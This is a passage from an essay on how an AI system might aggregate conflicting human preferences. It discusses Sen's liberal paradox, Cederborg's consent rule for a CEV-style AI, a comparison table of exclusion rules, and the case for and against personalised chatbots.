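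Each option now ranks below another one. Respecting both rights means Lewd reads the book, although both people would prefer Prude to read it. An AI system could not always let users control their own reading and also follow every preference they all shared.

The shared preference depends entirely on what each person wants the other to do. If the system counted only personal preferences, it would count Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to, which do not conflict. Excluding external preferences therefore leads to the same outcome as respecting the rights, and it likewise overrides a preference that everybody holds. The planner in Harsanyi's theorem is never allowed to do this, at least if the theorem is about what people want rather than what is good for them.

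Chang proposes letting people trade their rights. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude reads it, and both would prefer the result. The trade would be awkward to enforce, though, because Prude would still rather not read the book, and someone would have to check that he read it. More generally, Chang argues that a theory of fairness can follow shared preferences whenever they exist and apply its other principles only when people disagree. This is a reply to the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who claim that anyone who values fairness in itself must sometimes favour rules that make everyone worse off.

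In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2019) describe another solution, which gives people the final say only when their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" (roughly, serious harm) on others. If Prude's disgust counts as such a harm, Lewd loses the right to read the book, and the people who are most easily offended control what others read. If it doesn't, the paradox remains.

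The paradox arises only when people care more about what others read than about what they read themselves. Probably few people do, but they include the fanatics whose influence the rights are supposed to limit. If rights give way whenever everyone agrees, a fanatic can still offer to trade. An offer differs from a threat of punishment, though, because Lewd can refuse it and keep the book.

### Cederborg's consent rule

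In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg states his own proposal as a rule about Steve, one member of a large group of people whom a powerful AI represents. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it meets one of these conditions:

- it counts as concern for Steve's well-being;
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule would apply to everyone in the group. Cederborg presents it as one example from a large range of designs and does not claim it would be enough to make such an AI safe.

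The rule deals well with minorities who want to hurt others. A fanatic's wish to punish heretics shows no concern for them, and they would not approve of it, so the rule excludes it and the fanatic has no threat to bargain with. A reviewer of the essay notes that the problem can arise even among five people dividing cake and spankings, if one of them is a sadist. In the earlier example of 20 cakes, nine heretics and a fanatic who resents every cake they get, bargaining gave the fanatic 11 cakes. If the AI ignored his resentment, everyone would get two.

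It is much less clear what makes a preference "about" Steve, since almost everything a powerful AI does affects somebody. Suppose Ann wants a new road that would shorten her journey to work by ten minutes but run past Steve's bedroom window. If every preference that affects Steve is about him, the AI must ignore Ann's wish, because it shows no concern for him and he would not approve. But Steve's wish to stop the road affects Ann, so the AI must ignore that too. Similarly, among the 100 people choosing a policy, the sixty who prefer A and the forty who prefer B each have a preference that affects the other group, so the AI would have to ignore all 100 preferences.

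On a narrower reading, a preference is about Steve only if the person holding it would lose interest if Steve were not affected. Ann would want the road even if nobody lived beside it, so her preference counts, and so do those of the sixty. The rule now works, but it doesn't protect Steve from a majority that would ruin his life for a slight convenience, because people who are indifferent to him have no preference about him. The AI still needs an aggregation rule to weigh Ann's ten minutes against Steve's sleep.

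"Concern" is also open to interpretation. A believer who thinks punishment will save Steve's soul may be sincerely concerned for his well-being, and the AI could then count the believer's wish without Steve's approval. Requiring his approval in every case would prevent this, but it would also stop the AI from acting on his family's wish that it not encourage his gambling.

The table below applies Cederborg's rule, on the narrower reading, to several wishes and compares it with the other two proposals. It assumes that only humans have standing and that Harsanyi's exclusion covers cruelty to animals.

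| Wish | Personal preferences only (Dworkin) | No antisocial preferences (Harsanyi) | Consent rule (Cederborg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist wants Steve to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| A friend wants Steve to be happy | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| A believer wants Steve to obey God's law, for God's sake | Ignored | Counted | Ignored unless Steve approves |
| An owner wants to hurt a puppy | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
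| A neighbour wants the puppy spared | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| One of the sixty wants policy A | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Someone in agony wants policy C to end it | Counted | Counted | Counted |

None of the proposals helps the forty, because the sixty want A for their own sake and wish nobody any harm. But the proposals also don't weaken the claim of someone in agony, which is an advantage over rescaling or capping.

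### Giving everyone their own system

Some conflicts exist only because everyone has to share one answer. If A, B and C were settings on each person's own chatbot, the sixty could choose A, thirty-nine of the others could choose B, and the remaining person could choose C. Everyone would get their first choice, and total utility would be 180 + 351 + 1,000 = 1,531, higher than under any shared policy. A college-advice chatbot could likewise tell poorer students about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to richer ones.

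Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this approach on the grounds that pooled feedback serves an "average user" who may not exist, whereas personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform ordinary ones by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. She also argues that the computing demands are manageable, because developers can fit a small add-on for each user instead of a whole model, and one graphics processor can serve thousands of these add-ons. The benchmark result shows that models can learn what individual users want, but it doesn't cover cases where giving one user what they want leaves another worse off.

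Gârbacea accepts that personalisation should have limits. Tone, length, format and technical level can be personalised, but sensitive or value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone. The case for personalisation is therefore clearest for matters such as style, where being in a minority disadvantages people least.

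Personalisation also leaves out many external preferences without anyone having to examine people's motives. The believer who wants C can have a chatbot that refuses to help with blasphemy, but cannot stop other people's chatbots from helping. This limits fanatical influence, but it also limits the influence of animal advocates, because a chatbot that refuses to help its own user hurt animals doesn't prevent other users from getting that help from theirs.

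Some decisions cannot be personal. Robinson's example is how self-driving cars should behave when they cannot avoid a crash, which directly affects everyone involved. Suppose each owner can choose a setting that reduces their own annual risk of death by one in a million but adds three in a million to the combined risk of everyone else. If every owner selfishly chooses it, each person's risk falls by one in a million because of their own car and rises by three in a million because of the others, a net increase of two in a million. As with Prude and Lewd, letting each person decide leads to an outcome when there is another they would all prefer.

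One person's chatbot can also affect others by changing what that person believes. Gârbacea warns that personalised systems could manipulate users, reinforce their existing views or make them too comfortable with their current values to reconsider them. Public debate also becomes harder if everyone gets different information. This could be especially bad for a permanent minority, which may be able to stop losing votes only by persuading some of the majority. A single shared model could also harm debate. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

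Finally, somebody has to decide which matters are personal. Gârbacea would exclude behaviour that harms other people from personalisation, but a believer may think that blasphemy harms everyone. Gabriel has suggested aligning AI with human rights if there is enough agreement about them, and Robinson replies that such principles can settle only what people agree on. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation, with ways to challenge the results, as in a legal system. The participants would still need a rule for making decisions when they disagree, and a majority could use that rule to decide that a minority's way of life is not a personal matter.
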